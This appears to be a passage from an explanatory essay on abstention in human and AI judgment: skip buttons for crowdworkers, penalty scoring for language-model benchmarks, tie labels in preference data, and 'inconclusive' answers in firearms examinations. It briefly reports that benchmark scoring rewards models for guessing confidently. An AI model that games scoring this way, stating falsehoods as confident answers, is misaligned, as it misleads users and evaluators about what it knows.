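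The error rate can fall this much without anyone working more carefully. Suppose workers without a skip option get 12.5 of 100 bridge photos wrong, and 10 of those errors come from coin-toss guesses on 20 photos. If they skip those 20, they make 2.5 errors on the other 80, which cuts the error rate by 75%, from 12.5% to about 3%.

A fairer test also counts the skipped questions. For the five multiple-choice tasks, Shah and Zhou repeatedly drew between 3 and 11 workers at random for each question and took a majority vote. Error rates were lower with skipping in most cases, often by half or more, presumably because guesses no longer outvoted informed answers. Workers skip hard questions more often, a case of informative missingness, so the majority on a hard question may consist of one or two people. Shah and Zhou suggest passing such questions to an expert or to more workers.

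The first group had neither a skip button nor a penalty for wrong answers, so the experiments changed two things at once. A group with the button and ordinary pay would have shown how much the payment rule adds. Shah and Zhou call the experiments preliminary and didn't expect moderate changes in the payment amounts to matter much, since workers had only a few minutes to get used to the rule. The results are good evidence that a skip button with a steep penalty produces better labels for the same money, but much weaker evidence that workers skip at the intended level of confidence.

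### Risk, overconfidence and shared mistakes

The basic rule is designed for workers who care only about expected pay, but many people would rather have a certain $0.10 than a 55% chance of $0.20. Suppose a worker's satisfaction is proportional to the square root of their pay. Doubling the pay then multiplies satisfaction by only 1.41, so the worker will answer only when more than 71% sure. In the dog example, this worker would skip the second question as well as the third.

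Shah and Zhou show how to correct for this if the designer knows how the worker feels about risk. Here the pay would start at 1.25 cents and quadruple with each correct answer. But a worker who doesn't mind risk would then answer whenever they were more than 25% sure, so no single rule suits both workers. Shah and Zhou think the problem is minor because workers do dozens or hundreds of small tasks a day and their luck evens out. That is reasonable for photos of dogs, but less so for a specialist who earns most of a week's income from reviewing a few long AI answers.

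Workers can also misjudge how likely they are to be right. If *T* is 2/3, someone who feels 80% sure but is right only half the time will answer questions they should skip. In one set of simulations, Shah and Zhou let workers' real accuracy differ from their confidence by a random amount, typically around ten percentage points, and skipping still reduced errors. But the simulated workers were overconfident as often as underconfident, so the results don't cover workers who are overconfident in general.

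The proof also assumes that a worker's chances of being right on different questions are independent. Suppose a rater is 60% sure of having understood a guideline, and every verdict depends on it. With *T* = 2/3, the rater should skip everything. But if there are three gold questions, answering them all gives a 60% chance of multiplying the pay by 1.5 three times, which is a factor of about 3.4. Expected pay roughly doubles, so the rater has an incentive to answer. The additive rule doesn't have this problem, because the pay for one question doesn't depend on the others.

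### Cases without a known answer

Both rules need gold questions, but the hardest cases in AI oversight can't be used as gold questions. If nobody knows whether a long proof or a piece of security advice is correct, the designer can't use it to set a reviewer's pay. The designer can take gold questions from easier cases, but this works only if reviewers can't tell the easier cases from the hardest ones. Once reviewers notice that the hardest cases are never gold, they have no financial reason to skip them, because a wrong guess can't lower their pay.

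Mistakes in the answer key are another danger, especially under double or nothing. If 5% of the gold answers are wrong, a perfect worker facing seven gold questions, as in the dog-breed task, will lose the whole bonus about 30% of the time. Correct gold answers are harder to establish for the quality of medical advice than for a dog's breed.

Gold questions can be past cases whose answers later became known, or cases with a deliberately planted mistake. These cases might not resemble the ones that remain unsettled.

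### Penalty scoring for exams and AI models

Some exams discourage guessing in a similar way, by penalizing wrong answers. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) gives India's engineering entrance exam, the JEE, and earlier versions of the American SAT as examples. Most AI benchmarks have no such penalty. Of the ten popular ones the researchers examined, nine gave a point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". Under this scoring, a model that always guesses will outscore an equally knowledgeable model that admits uncertainty. The researchers argue that this helps explain why models confidently state falsehoods, since developers train and select models to do well on such tests.

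They propose stating a confidence level *t* in each question. A correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0 and a wrong answer loses *t*/(1 − *t*) points. The expected score for answering is

*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*)

which is above zero only when *p* is greater than *t*. A wrong answer costs 1 point if *t* is 0.5, 3 points if it is 0.75 and 9 points if it is 0.9.

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, give *t* points for abstaining instead, which creates the same incentive. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) uses a third scale. All of them make a 75% confidence level the dividing line with these scores:

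| Scoring rule | Correct | "I don't know" | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty for errors | 1 | 0 | −3 |
| Reward for abstaining | 1 | 0.75 | 0 |
| *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* | 0.25 | 0 | −0.75 |
| Double or nothing (multipliers) | 1.33 | 1 | 0 |

The multipliers in the last row are the scores in the second row divided by 0.75. Shah and Zhou multiply them together across questions, whereas a test's total is the sum of its scores.

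### Models told what a wrong answer costs

A penalty stated in a prompt differs somewhat from a worker's pay, because the model loses nothing by answering wrongly unless developers use its score for training or to choose which model to release. If they don't, the penalty works as an instruction, which the model may or may not follow.

Kalai and colleagues (2026) tested Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 with stated scoring rules on 4,326 short factual questions. The models abstained more as *t* rose. But *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026) reports that when *t* was 0.75 or 0.9, all four would have scored higher by answering "I don't know" to every question.

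Moon tested 12 versions of small open models and found that the value of *t* hardly affected how often they abstained. With *t* at 0.75, adding a line that told them to reply with only an answer or "I abstain" raised average abstention from 20% to 91%. With that line in place, raising *t* from 0.5 to 0.9 changed abstention by less than one percentage point. Without it, the same increase lowered abstention by 5.5 points, although a higher *t* is a stricter rule and should never make a model answer more often.

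Poor self-knowledge can't be the whole explanation. Moon also told the models how likely their answer was to be correct, and their decisions to abstain still barely depended on the threshold. Two somewhat larger models, Qwen3-14B and Phi-4, responded to a supplied probability. But when they had to judge their own answers, raising *t* from 0.5 to 0.9 increased their abstention by only about three points.

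Other tests had similar results. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) varied the stated penalty, and abstention barely changed. *I-CALM* (2026) found that models responded much more to a reward for saying "I don't know" than to the size of the penalty for errors. Moon suggests that whether abstaining earns a reward may matter more than how large the reward is. Similarly, the skip button in the Mechanical Turk experiments may have worked partly by making it clear that skipping was acceptable.

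Training with the penalty is closer to paying a worker. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) aims to train one model to follow any stated threshold, and describes an earlier attempt in which the model failed to learn a consistent strategy. Moon trained a small model on examples of when to answer at thresholds of 0.5 and 0.9. It then answered 31% of questions at 0.5 but only 17% at the more lenient threshold of 0.3. A version trained at four thresholds did better, answering 64% at 0.3, 27% at 0.5 and 5% at 0.75. But when Moon added "Keep your reply to a few words" to the prompt at 0.75, the share it answered rose from 5% to 93%.

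## Preference raters who may call two AI answers equal

Developers often ask people which of two AI answers is better, and use the replies to train and rank chatbots. When raters can declare a tie, they often do. Some ties are judgments that the answers are equal and others are abstentions, but many datasets record both the same way.

### From comparisons to rewards and rankings

To train a chatbot on human preferences, a developer collects comparisons, fits a reward model that predicts them, and then trains the chatbot to write answers that the reward model scores highly. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes the usual reward model, which uses a formula that the statisticians Bradley and Terry published in 1952. Each answer has a score *r*, and the chance that a rater prefers A to B is

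P(A preferred) = e^(*r*A) / (e^(*r*A) + e^(*r*B))

If answer A's score is one point higher than answer B's, the formula gives a 73% chance that a rater will prefer A. Training adjusts the scores until the formula fits the raters' choices as well as possible. The formula doesn't allow for ties, so a developer whose raters call some answers equal has to drop those ties, convert them into preferences or use another formula.

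*Chatbot Arena* (2024) describes a public leaderboard that ranks models by visitors' votes. A visitor asks two anonymous models the same question and picks the better answer or declares a draw. The rating system treats each vote like the result of a chess game. Under the Elo system, for example, a draw counts as half a win for each side, so the higher-rated model loses points and the lower-rated one gains them.

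### Which labels raters can choose

In *Command A* (2025), a report on a language model for businesses, raters scored each answer from 1 to 5 and then chose among five labels: A or B "much better", A or B "slightly better", and "Tie". The developers counted each tie as half a win.

Other projects offer several labels that name no winner. The instructions for *Aya Model* (2024), a multilingual language model, include "Both good", "Both bad" and "Incomprehensible prompt". They tell raters to use ties "sparingly, only if you really can't decide", but also to choose "Both good" if the answers follow the guidelines equally well, so a tie can record either uncertainty or a judgment that the answers are equal. *Which Prompts Make The Difference?* (2023) counted "both good" and "both bad" as ties, along with pairs on which the raters' votes split evenly. Every rater may have had a clear preference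 in those split votes.

*Learning When to Trust via Selective Context Preference Optimization* (2026) separates "Tie" from "Both bad / cannot judge", but the second label still combines bad answers with an inability to judge, and these problems require different responses. A label such as "negligibly better or unsure" would combine a small difference with an unknown one. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) gave AI judges the option "Cannot assess / not applicable", which could mean that the judge lacks information or that the question doesn't fit the case.

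Raters often choose ties when they can. In three Chatbot Arena datasets, between 30% and 40% of votes are draws. In *Enhancing LLM Metacognition via Cognitive Pairwise Training* (2026), three annotators compared 100 pairs using separate labels for good and bad ties, and declared ties on 41, 48 and 53 of them. All three gave the same label to 70 pairs, so their ties were mostly not random or lazy, though they had detailed criteria to apply.

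### Three meanings of a tie

Suppose a user asks how vaccines work. Answer A is three sentences long, while answer B fills a page and includes a paragraph on immune cells. Three raters press "tie", each for a different reason.

| What the rater thinks | What should happen to the reward model |
|---|---|
| Both answers are accurate and equally useful | It should give A and B nearly the same score |
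| I can't tell whether the paragraph on immune cells is right | It should learn nothing from this rater, and an immunologist should judge the pair |
| A is better for users who want a short answer and B for those who want detail, and the instructions don't say which matters | It should learn when each is better, once the developer has clarified the instructions or recorded both verdicts |

If the reward model scores A one point higher, counting the tie as half a win for each answer will bring their scores closer together. This is correct if the answers are equally good. But if the rater couldn't tell which was better and the paragraph on immune cells is wrong, A should score higher, and the tie wrongly shrinks its lead. If the instructions were unclear, equal scores would not train the chatbot to give short answers to people who want them.

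Forced choice has the same problem, but it is harder to see. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) argues that raters' choices range from stable preferences to answers with no preference behind them, much like the non-attitudes in opinion surveys. It also argues that developers have no tools yet for telling where in that range a given choice falls.

### Dropping ties or counting them as half a win

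If model A beats model B on 36 of 100 questions, loses on 24 and ties on 40, its win rate is 60% without the ties and 56% with each tie counted as half a win. The 60% is the better estimate if the raters couldn't tell which answer was better on those 40 questions and the questions were otherwise like the rest. If the answers were equally good, the 60% leaves out how often the models perform alike. A record of 12 wins, 8 losses and 80 ties also gives 60% without the ties, although the models differed on only 20 questions.

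Dropping ties also removes examples of small differences from a reward model's training data. *Reward Lightning* (2026), a study of video generation, reports that the standard formula often gives tied pairs sizeable score gaps, and that a version that models ties brings these gaps close to zero. Half-wins can cause the opposite error. *A practical guide and software for analysing pairwise comparison experiments* (2017) simulated observers who chose "no preference" whenever a difference was small. Splitting these answers equally between the two options made the results look more precise but understated real differences. The guide advises against offering a "no preference" option because its software couldn't model ties.

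A better method is to predict ties along with preferences. McElfresh, Chan and colleagues (2020), in *Indecision Modeling*, describe several ways to do this. In the simplest, *d* is A's score minus B's, and *λ* is a threshold that determines how readily the rater declares a tie:

P(A preferred) = e^*d* / (e^*d* + e^(−*d*) + e^*λ*)

P(tie) = e^*λ* / (e^*d* + e^(−*d*) + e^*λ*)

The chance of preferring B has e^(−*d*) on top instead. With *λ* = 1, the formula gives these probabilities:

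| A's lead (*d*) | A preferred | Tie | B preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 21% | 58% | 21% |
| 1 | 47% | 47% | 6% |
| 2 | 72% | 27% | 1% |

When A's lead equals *λ*, a tie is as likely as a preference for A. A developer can estimate *λ* and the scores together from the data, without deciding in advance how much a tie should count. *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties* (2024) found benefits from a related formula but had no human-labeled dataset with ties to test it on.

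These formulas treat a tie as a small difference in quality. If a rater calls two answers equal because they know too little to notice that one is dangerously wrong, the reward model will learn to score the two about equally. A separate "I can't judge this" label would prevent that, because the developer could keep those pairs out of the training data.

### What draws between chatbots track

Two answers can also be equally good even when one model is better than the other. In *Drawing Conclusions from Draws*, Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) examined about 160,000 votes from three Chatbot Arena datasets covering text chat, web search and questions about images. They went through the votes in order, using the models' current ratings to predict each result, including draws, before updating the ratings. They then repeated this without updating the ratings after draws.

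Ignoring draws improved the predictions of each of four rating systems, with average relative gains between 0.5% and 3%. Predictions of draws also improved. Skipping the same number of randomly chosen votes made almost no difference. The absolute gains are small. On the web search data, for example, the accuracy of the Bradley-Terry system rose from 46.3% to 47.3%. But if draws were good evidence that two models are equal, ignoring a third of the votes should have made the predictions worse.

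Draws depended more on the question than on the models. Tang and colleagues had GPT-4.1 rate 3,000 questions for difficulty and subjectivity on scales from 0 to 5. Draws were 37% more likely on questions rated 0 for difficulty and 35% more likely on those rated 0 for subjectivity. They were hardly more common between models with similar ratings than between models with very different ratings.

If two chatbots both answer an easy question correctly, such as by naming Paris as the capital of France, a draw is the correct verdict on the answers but little evidence of which chatbot is better. Under Elo, a chatbot rated 100 points above its opponent is expected to score 0.64, where a win is 1 and a draw is 0.5. With a step size of 32, a draw lowers its rating by about 4.5 points, even though its answer was correct.

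Tang and colleagues didn't find significantly more draws on the hardest questions, so draws don't seem to be more common where expert judgment matters most. This is only partly reassuring, because a visitor who can't follow two long proofs may vote for the one that looks more professional instead of declaring a draw. We also can't tell from the votes how many visitors pressed "draw" to avoid reading both answers.

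### Marking every defensible verdict

Raters can mark every verdict they find defensible when the instructions allow more than one. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025), the published version of the study of toxicity ratings described earlier, examined how this affects the choice of an AI judge. Developers usually choose the judge that agrees most with people's forced-choice ratings.

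Forcing raters to choose one answer can hide that they find both defensible. Suppose 60% of raters call a comment "not toxic" and 40% call it "toxic". If none of them sees a case for the other answer, 40% find "toxic" defensible. If half of those who chose "not toxic" would also have accepted "toxic", 70% do. A filter that blocks comments when at least half of raters find "toxic" defensible should allow the comment in the first case and block it in the second, but the forced-choice data are the same in both. Guerdan and colleagues prove that adding raters can't solve this problem, because many different patterns of opinion would produce the same forced choices.

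Their experiments used 11 rating tasks, including toxicity, factual consistency and the fluency of summaries:

1. They took existing forced-choice ratings, with at least three human ratings per item.
2. They had each AI judge rate every item ten times in each format, once picking a single answer and once marking all reasonable ones.
3. Nobody had asked the human raters to mark all reasonable answers. The researchers therefore assumed a probability that someone who picked, say, "not toxic" would also have accepted "toxic", and varied it over the range they had measured for the AI judges.
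4. They compared the judge that each measure of agreement selected with the judge that actually did best at filtering outputs or estimating how many had a given property.

The published version covers nine commercial models and reports that the usual methods selected judges that performed up to 31% worse than those selected with the multiple-answer format. An earlier version covers eight models, which are now old, and ranks them as judges of toxicity. Claude 3.5 Sonnet ranked first under forced choice, and Mistral Small ranked seventh. When the researchers allowed for several reasonable ratings, Mistral Small ranked first, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet was 30% less consistent with human decisions.

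The reversal happens because people and models settle unclear cases differently. A person and an AI judge may both find "toxic" and "not toxic" defensible, but pick different labels when allowed only one. Another judge may pick the same label as the person but reject the other label, which the person would also accept.

The human side of these results is partly simulated, so they show how badly forced choice could mislead a developer. The size of the error in practice depends on how often real raters see two defensible answers. Guerdan and colleagues found that a developer can measure this by collecting both kinds of ratings on just 100 items, which worked almost as well as knowing the exact relationship between the formats. They also suggest adding a "Maybe" or "Tie" option with precise instructions on when to use it. However, marking all defensible answers may take more effort, so a tired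 rater could mark only the first one that comes to mind.

### Kidney patients and a coin

McElfresh and colleagues tested what happens when people can decline to choose. They showed Mechanical Turk workers 15 pairs of imaginary patients who needed a kidney, and described each patient's age, drinking habits and number of young dependents. One group of 60 had to choose which patient in each pair would get the only kidney. Another group of 62 could flip a coin instead, and did so 30% of the time.

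In each pair, the same patient got more votes in both groups. If people flip coins only when they have no preference, counting each flip as half a vote should reproduce the forced-choice result. Dropping the flips should also reproduce it if the people who flip are otherwise like those who choose.

| Format | Share of votes for the more popular patient |
|---|---|
| Forced choice | 83% |
| Coin option, flips dropped | 89% |
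| Coin option, flips counted as half-votes | 77% |

Neither method worked, and the researchers rejected both assumptions statistically. Their test overstates the certainty of that result because it pooled all the votes, even though each person cast 15. About 71% of the coin flips would have to be counted as votes for the more popular patient to match the forced-choice figure. The people who flipped a coin therefore seem to have had a preference on average, but a weaker one than the people who chose.

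McElfresh and colleagues give the example of two patients who differ only by one drink a week. Forced to choose, people overwhelmingly gave the kidney to the lighter drinker, but most preferred to flip a coin when they could. An AI system trained on the forced choices would learn that one drink a week should decide who gets a kidney, though most participants apparently thought it shouldn't. In the pair with the most coin flips, 35 of 62 people chose the coin and the rest favored one patient by 22 to 5. When people had to choose, the vote for that patient was 54 to 6, so almost everyone who wanted a coin flip would probably have chosen that patient if pressed.

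A larger survey showed that people choose to flip a coin for different reasons. Of the 106 participants who did so at least once, 29 best fit the formula in which people flip when the difference between patients is small. Another 22 best fit a formula in which people avoid choosing when both patients seem deserving. A neural network fit best for another 30, but it doesn't show why they flipped. These counts are rough because each person's fit used only 20 answers.

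### What forced guesses are worth

The best argument for forced choice is that a guess can contain information the guesser isn't aware of. Peirce and Jastrow showed this on themselves in *On Small Differences in Sensation* (1885). One operated a modified post-office scale that pressed on the other's fingertip, and shuffled cards determined whether the pressure rose and then fell or fell and then rose. The subject had to say which had happened and rate his confidence from 0 to 3, where 0 meant that it seemed "nonsensical to answer at all".

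They reported zero confidence in 71% of their 4,775 judgments. With an "unsure" button, they would presumably have skipped most of these. Yet two-thirds of the zero-confidence judgments were right, compared with the half expected by chance. If 25 people each have a two-thirds chance of being right and their errors are independent, the majority will be right about 96% of the time. A reward model can benefit in a similar way even if only one rater sees each pair, because it learns patterns across thousands of pairs.

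Averaging removes only errors that point in different directions, however. Raters who can't assess the paragraph on immune cells may all lean toward answer B because it is longer, and using a thousand of them instead of ten will only make the mistake look more certain. Unlike paid raters, Peirce and Jastrow also always had a real difference to detect and were trying hard to detect it. Random guesses from raters on flat pay only add noise.

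Asking raters to break ties can make their results look better without making them more accurate. *SAM Audio* (2025), a report on a model that isolates sounds, found that raters agreed more when they had to state a preference after scoring two outputs. The gaps between their scores also grew by about 0.15 points on average. The raters may have noticed real differences, but they would also agree more if they all broke ties in favor of the louder recording.

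A tie can be more informative than a choice. A preference for A shows only that A's score is higher, whereas an honest tie between equal answers shows that the scores are close. In *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons*, Flanigan and Si (2026) had a program question simulated people to learn how they weighed five features of a patient. The program needed considerably fewer questions when people could report indecision. Letting them distinguish indifference (nothing important favors either option) from conflict (strong reasons favor both) helped, but a single "undecided" answer helped too. The option may help less with real raters, because the simulated people used it exactly as the model of their behavior assumed.

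Raters can also give a verdict and a confidence rating together, as Peirce and Jastrow did. Peirce was right in 62% of his judgments at confidence 0, 82% at 1, 90% at 2 and 97% at 3. With both, an analyst can give weak guesses less weight instead of discarding them. A tie doesn't record which answer the rater would have guessed, and a verdict without a confidence rating could be a guess or a firm judgment.

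## Firearms examiners who answer "inconclusive"

When police find a spent cartridge case at a crime scene, they may ask a firearms examiner whether a suspect's gun fired it. Examiners may answer "inconclusive", and in experiments they often do. Researchers running these experiments know which gun fired each cartridge, so they can see which comparisons examiners decline to judge and how much this affects the error rate. Forensic scientists and statisticians disagree sharply about how to count inconclusive answers, and anyone who lets AI judges abstain must also decide how to count abstentions.

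### One gun or two

A cartridge case is the metal casing left over when a gun fires. The examiner compares the case from the crime scene with cases test-fired from the suspect's gun, starting with features that all guns of one design share, such as caliber. If these match, the examiner uses a microscope to compare the fine scratches and dents left by imperfections in the individual gun.

US examiners generally choose among three conclusions. "Identification" means the marks on two cartridge cases agree well enough to conclude that one gun fired both, and "elimination" means the marks differ enough to conclude that two guns did. If the marks justify neither conclusion, the examiner answers "inconclusive". Their professional association, AFTE, also lets examiners note whether an inconclusive pair leans toward identification, elimination or neither.

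Under *Daubert*, a 1993 US Supreme Court decision on scientific evidence, judges should ordinarily consider a technique's known or potential error rate before they admit testimony based on it. If examiners could answer only "identification" or "elimination", every answer would be right or wrong and the error rate would be easy to calculate.

### Few errors and many abstentions

Guyll, Madon and colleagues (2023), in *Validity of forensic cartridge-case comparisons*, mailed test kits to 228 examiners in crime laboratories across the United States. Each kit held eight comparisons. In each one, the examiner received three cases from one pistol and had to decide whether the same pistol had fired a fourth. The examiners gave these 1,811 answers:

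| Truth | Identification | Inconclusive | Elimination | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same gun | 851 | 59 | 1 | 911 |
| Different guns | 5 | 323 | 572 | 900 |

Only six of the 1,429 conclusive answers were wrong. When examiners reached a conclusion, they were correct on 99.9% of same-gun pairs and 99.1% of different-gun pairs. But 21% of all answers were inconclusive. When inconclusive answers are included, examiners correctly identified 93.4% of same-gun pairs and correctly eliminated only 63.5% of different-gun pairs. Inconclusive answers were about 5.5 times as common for different-gun pairs as for same-gun pairs.

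This is a clear case of informative missingness, because the chance of an inconclusive answer depended on whether the pair came from the same gun. Dropping the inconclusive answers therefore distorts the proportion of same-gun pairs as well as the error rate. About half of all pairs in the experiment came from the same gun, compared with 60% of the pairs that received a conclusive answer.

Dropping inconclusive answers also hides which cases are hard. The researchers used two pistol models, the Beretta and the HiPoint, and the Beretta tends to leave fewer useful marks. When examiners gave a conclusive answer on a same-gun pair, they were right at least 99.8% of the time for both models. When inconclusive answers are counted, they identified 99.3% of same-gun pairs for the HiPoint but only 87.4% for the Beretta. If the hard cases came mostly from one group of people, dropping abstentions would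 also hide that.

### Why an inconclusive answer was evidence

An examiner who answers "inconclusive" makes no claim about whether one gun fired both cartridge cases, but the answer still changes the odds that one did. Guyll and colleagues measured this change with a likelihood ratio, which divides how often examiners give an answer when one gun fired both cases by how often they give it when two guns did. The ratio for inconclusive answers was 0.18, so an inconclusive answer cut the odds that one gun fired both cases by a factor of about 5.5.

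Suppose the other evidence makes it 80% likely that the suspect's gun fired the cartridge, or odds of 4 to 1. An "inconclusive" answer divides those odds by 5.5, leaving about 0.73 to 1, or a 42% chance. A juror who treats "inconclusive" as no evidence would stay at 80%. This mistake mostly harms innocent suspects, since their guns are the ones likely to produce different-gun pairs.

An AI judge's abstentions could be informative in the same way. If a judge that checks code for deliberately planted flaws abstains on 36% of flawed programs but only 6.5% of sound ones, a developer should look more closely at the programs it skips.

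One reason is that some examiners avoid eliminations. They believe that every gun leaves unique marks, so strong agreement between marks is enough for an identification. Disagreement is harder to interpret, because wear, debris or different ammunition could make the same gun leave different marks. Some laboratories therefore forbid eliminations based only on a gun's individual marks. In the experiment, 18% of examiners never eliminated a pair. They identified every same-gun pair and answered "inconclusive" on every different-gun pair, effectively using "inconclusive" in place of elimination.

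If these examiners received a typical mix of pairs, they gave about half of the 323 inconclusive answers on different-gun pairs. Without these examiners, the inconclusive rates would be roughly 22% for different-gun pairs and 8% for same-gun pairs. The policy explains much of the imbalance, but an inconclusive answer from the other examiners would still be evidence of different guns, since the rate for different-gun pairs would be nearly three times the rate for same-gun pairs.

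The imbalance can also be reversed. Luby and Kadane (2025), in *A Variance Decomposition Approach to Inconclusives in Forensic Black Box Studies*, analyzed a large fingerprint experiment in which examiners were 2.2 times as likely to reach no conclusion when the prints came from the same finger as when they came from different fingers. A likelihood ratio calculated from one group of judges may therefore be badly wrong for another.

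Cuellar, Vanderplas and colleagues (2024), in *Methodological Problems in Every Black-Box Study of Forensic Firearm Comparisons*, reject the likelihood ratios from the cartridge-case experiment altogether. Their objections include that it used too few guns, that the guns and examiners may not represent real casework, and that the analysis ignored missing responses. These are good reasons to distrust the exact ratios. The ratio for HiPoints alone, a 56-fold change in the odds, depends on just three inconclusive answers for same-gun pairs. The direction of the imbalance is more certain, because several other firearms experiments have found the same one.

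### Four ways to count the same answers

*Treatment of inconclusives in the AFTE range of conclusions* (Hofmann, Carriquiry and Vanderplas, 2020) recalculated the results of several experiments under different counting rules. In one, by Chapnick and colleagues, 76 examiners compared three-dimensional scans on a computer. On 693 different-gun comparisons, they made 3 false identifications, 254 inconclusive decisions and 436 correct eliminations. On 491 same-gun comparisons, they made 453 correct identifications, 38 inconclusive decisions and no false eliminations.

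| Inconclusive answers are | Error rate, different guns | Error rate, same gun |
|---|---|---|
| Excluded | 3/439 = 0.7% | 0/453 = 0% |
| Correct | 3/693 = 0.4% | 0/491 = 0% |
| Wrong | 257/693 = 37.1% | 38/491 = 7.7% |
| The same as eliminations | 3/693 = 0.4% | 38/491 = 7.7% |

Excluding inconclusive answers gives the selective risk. Counting them as correct adds them to the total without adding errors, which lowers the error rate unless it is already zero. The last row reflects the view that an inconclusive answer and an elimination have the same practical effect, because neither ties the suspect's gun to the crime.

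For comparisons involving different guns, the highest error rate in the table is 86 times the lowest. Both are calculated correctly, so a lawyer could quote either one to a judge as the experiment's error rate.

### How large the error rate could be

None of these rates shows how often examiners would have been wrong if they had judged every pair. The data do set limits, however. Suppose a judge faces 1,000 cases, abstains on 20% of them and is wrong on 2% of the rest:

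1. The judge gives 800 verdicts, and 16 of them are wrong.
2. If forced choice would have produced the right verdict on all 200 skipped cases, the total would still be 16 errors, or 1.6%.
3. If it would have produced the wrong verdict on all 200, the total would be 216 errors, or 21.6%.

More generally, if *a* is the share of cases skipped and *e* is the selective risk, then

lowest possible error rate = (1 − *a*) × *e*

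highest possible error rate = (1 − *a*) × *e* + *a*

The gap between the lowest and highest possible error rates under forced choice always equals the abstention rate. A larger sample would not narrow it, because the uncertainty comes from missing verdicts. A judge that abstains more can lower its selective risk while widening the range. If it abstains on 40% of cases and is wrong on 0.5% of the rest, its error rate under forced choice could be anywhere from 0.3% to 40.3%.

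Cuellar and colleagues recommend reporting both limits and note that the US Food and Drug Administration advises a similar procedure for medical tests with unclear results. They calculate both limits for an FBI experiment in which 173 volunteers made 8,640 comparisons, reported in *Accuracy of comparison decisions by forensic firearms examiners* (Monson, Smith and Peters, 2022). The published rate of false identifications for cartridge cases is below 1%, but the limits are 0.92% and 51.4%. For bullets, *Inconclusives, errors, and error rates in forensic firearms analysis* (Dorfman and Valliant, 2022) gives a range of 0.70% to 66.2%.

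The upper limits are very unlikely to be the true error rates, because examiners would reach them only if they were wrong about every pair they had wanted to call inconclusive, which is far worse than guessing. But an advocate who quotes only the lower limit assumes that examiners would be right about all of those pairs.

### Narrowing the range

Assumptions about the skipped cases can narrow the range. If they are at least as hard as the judged ones, forced verdicts on them would be wrong at least 2% of the time. If the judge would do no worse than a coin toss, at most half would be wrong. Together, these assumptions shrink the range in the 1,000-case example from 1.6–21.6% to 2.0–11.6%. The coin-toss assumption could fail if the skipped cases are misleading rather than just unclear, as when two guns happen to leave very similar marks.

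AFTE's subcategories offer some evidence in place of assumptions. In the experiment by Guyll and colleagues, the 323 inconclusive answers on different-gun pairs break down as follows:

| What the examiner noted | Answers |
|---|---|
| Leaned toward identification | 27 |
| Leaned toward elimination | 201 |
| Leaned neither way, or gave no detail | 95 |

If every examiner had been made to choose and had followed their leaning, the 27 inconclusive answers that leaned toward identification would have been errors. Counting these and the five false identifications, the error rate would be at least 3.6%. It would be 14.1% if all 95 neutral answers were also wrong. Without the leanings, the error rate could be anywhere from 0.6% to 36.4%. The leanings narrow the range less for the FBI's bullets, where a larger share of the answers were neutral. The same calculation gives a range of about 10% to 40%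 for those.

The most direct method, which also works for paid raters, is to require a verdict on a random sample of the skipped cases. Suppose the judge in the example has to decide 50 of the 200 skipped cases and gets 15 wrong. That suggests about 60 errors among all 200 and an overall error rate of about 7.6%, or roughly 5% to 10% allowing for chance in the sample. The sample has to be random because a judge who chooses which skipped cases to answer will choose the easier ones. Someone also has to know the right answers, which in AI oversight may mean paying an expert to work through the 50 cases.

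A test can also require both a verdict and a confidence rating on every case, as Peirce and Jastrow did. Scurich and Albright (2026), in *Assessing the foundations of forensic identification evidence*, recommend confidence ratings instead of the inconclusive option. Their reasoning comes from signal detection theory, which *How to make better forensic decisions* applies to this task. An examiner with an inconclusive option uses two cutoffs, one for how similar the marks must be to call an identification and one for how different they must be to call an elimination. Two examiners may be equally good at seeing differences but set different cutoffs, so one abstains more and makes fewer errors. With a verdict and a confidence rating for every pair, a researcher can separate skill from caution. In real cases, the examiner could still report that the evidence is too weak.

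### Can an inconclusive answer be a mistake?

One side of the dispute holds that an inconclusive answer is neither right nor wrong, because the two cartridge cases either came from the same gun or didn't, and an examiner who says "inconclusive" asserts neither. Guyll and colleagues take this view because they want to score answers only against the facts. *Are Inconclusive Decisions in Forensic Science as Deficient as They Are Said to Be?* (2019) defends the option with a formal analysis of decisions, much as Chow did for machines that read checks. It concludes that "inconclusive" can be defined as precisely as the other two answers.

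A critic complained that a handwriting study described inconclusive answers as neither correct nor incorrect but in effect counted them as correct. In *Reply to Kukucka*, Hicklin, Eisenhart and colleagues (2022) answered that they don't count these decisions as correct when calculating how often examiners are right. Both sides have a point, because inconclusive answers left in the total lower the error rate exactly as correct answers would, but also lower the rate of correct answers, as errors would. A reader who sees only the error rate will miss the second effect.

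Swofford, Lund and colleagues (2024), in *Inconclusive decisions and error rates in forensic science*, imagine a method that answers "inconclusive" every time. The method would be useless, but it would have no false identifications or false eliminations, the same as a method that gets every pair right.

The opposite view is that every inconclusive answer is an error, because the examiner failed to find the truth. Dorfman and Valliant point out that this failure deprives the prosecution of evidence if the guns were the same and the defense if they were different. Counting this way is a reasonable measure of the whole process, including damaged bullets and poor microscopes, but it is unfair to the examiner, since nobody can match a bullet too crushed to show any marks. It would also encourage guessing if laboratories judged examiners by it. In a 2023 proficiency test that Scurich and Albright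 discuss, one examiner planned to report an inconclusive result but wrongly believed that their laboratory no longer allowed it, and so gave the conclusion they were nearest to.

In 2020, the psychologists Itiel Dror and Nicholas Scurich argued that "inconclusive" is an error when the marks are clear enough for a conclusion, and that any other answer is an error when the marks are too poor, even if it turns out to be true. They suggested using a panel of experts, or the majority of examiners in a study, to decide which pairs of marks are clear enough.

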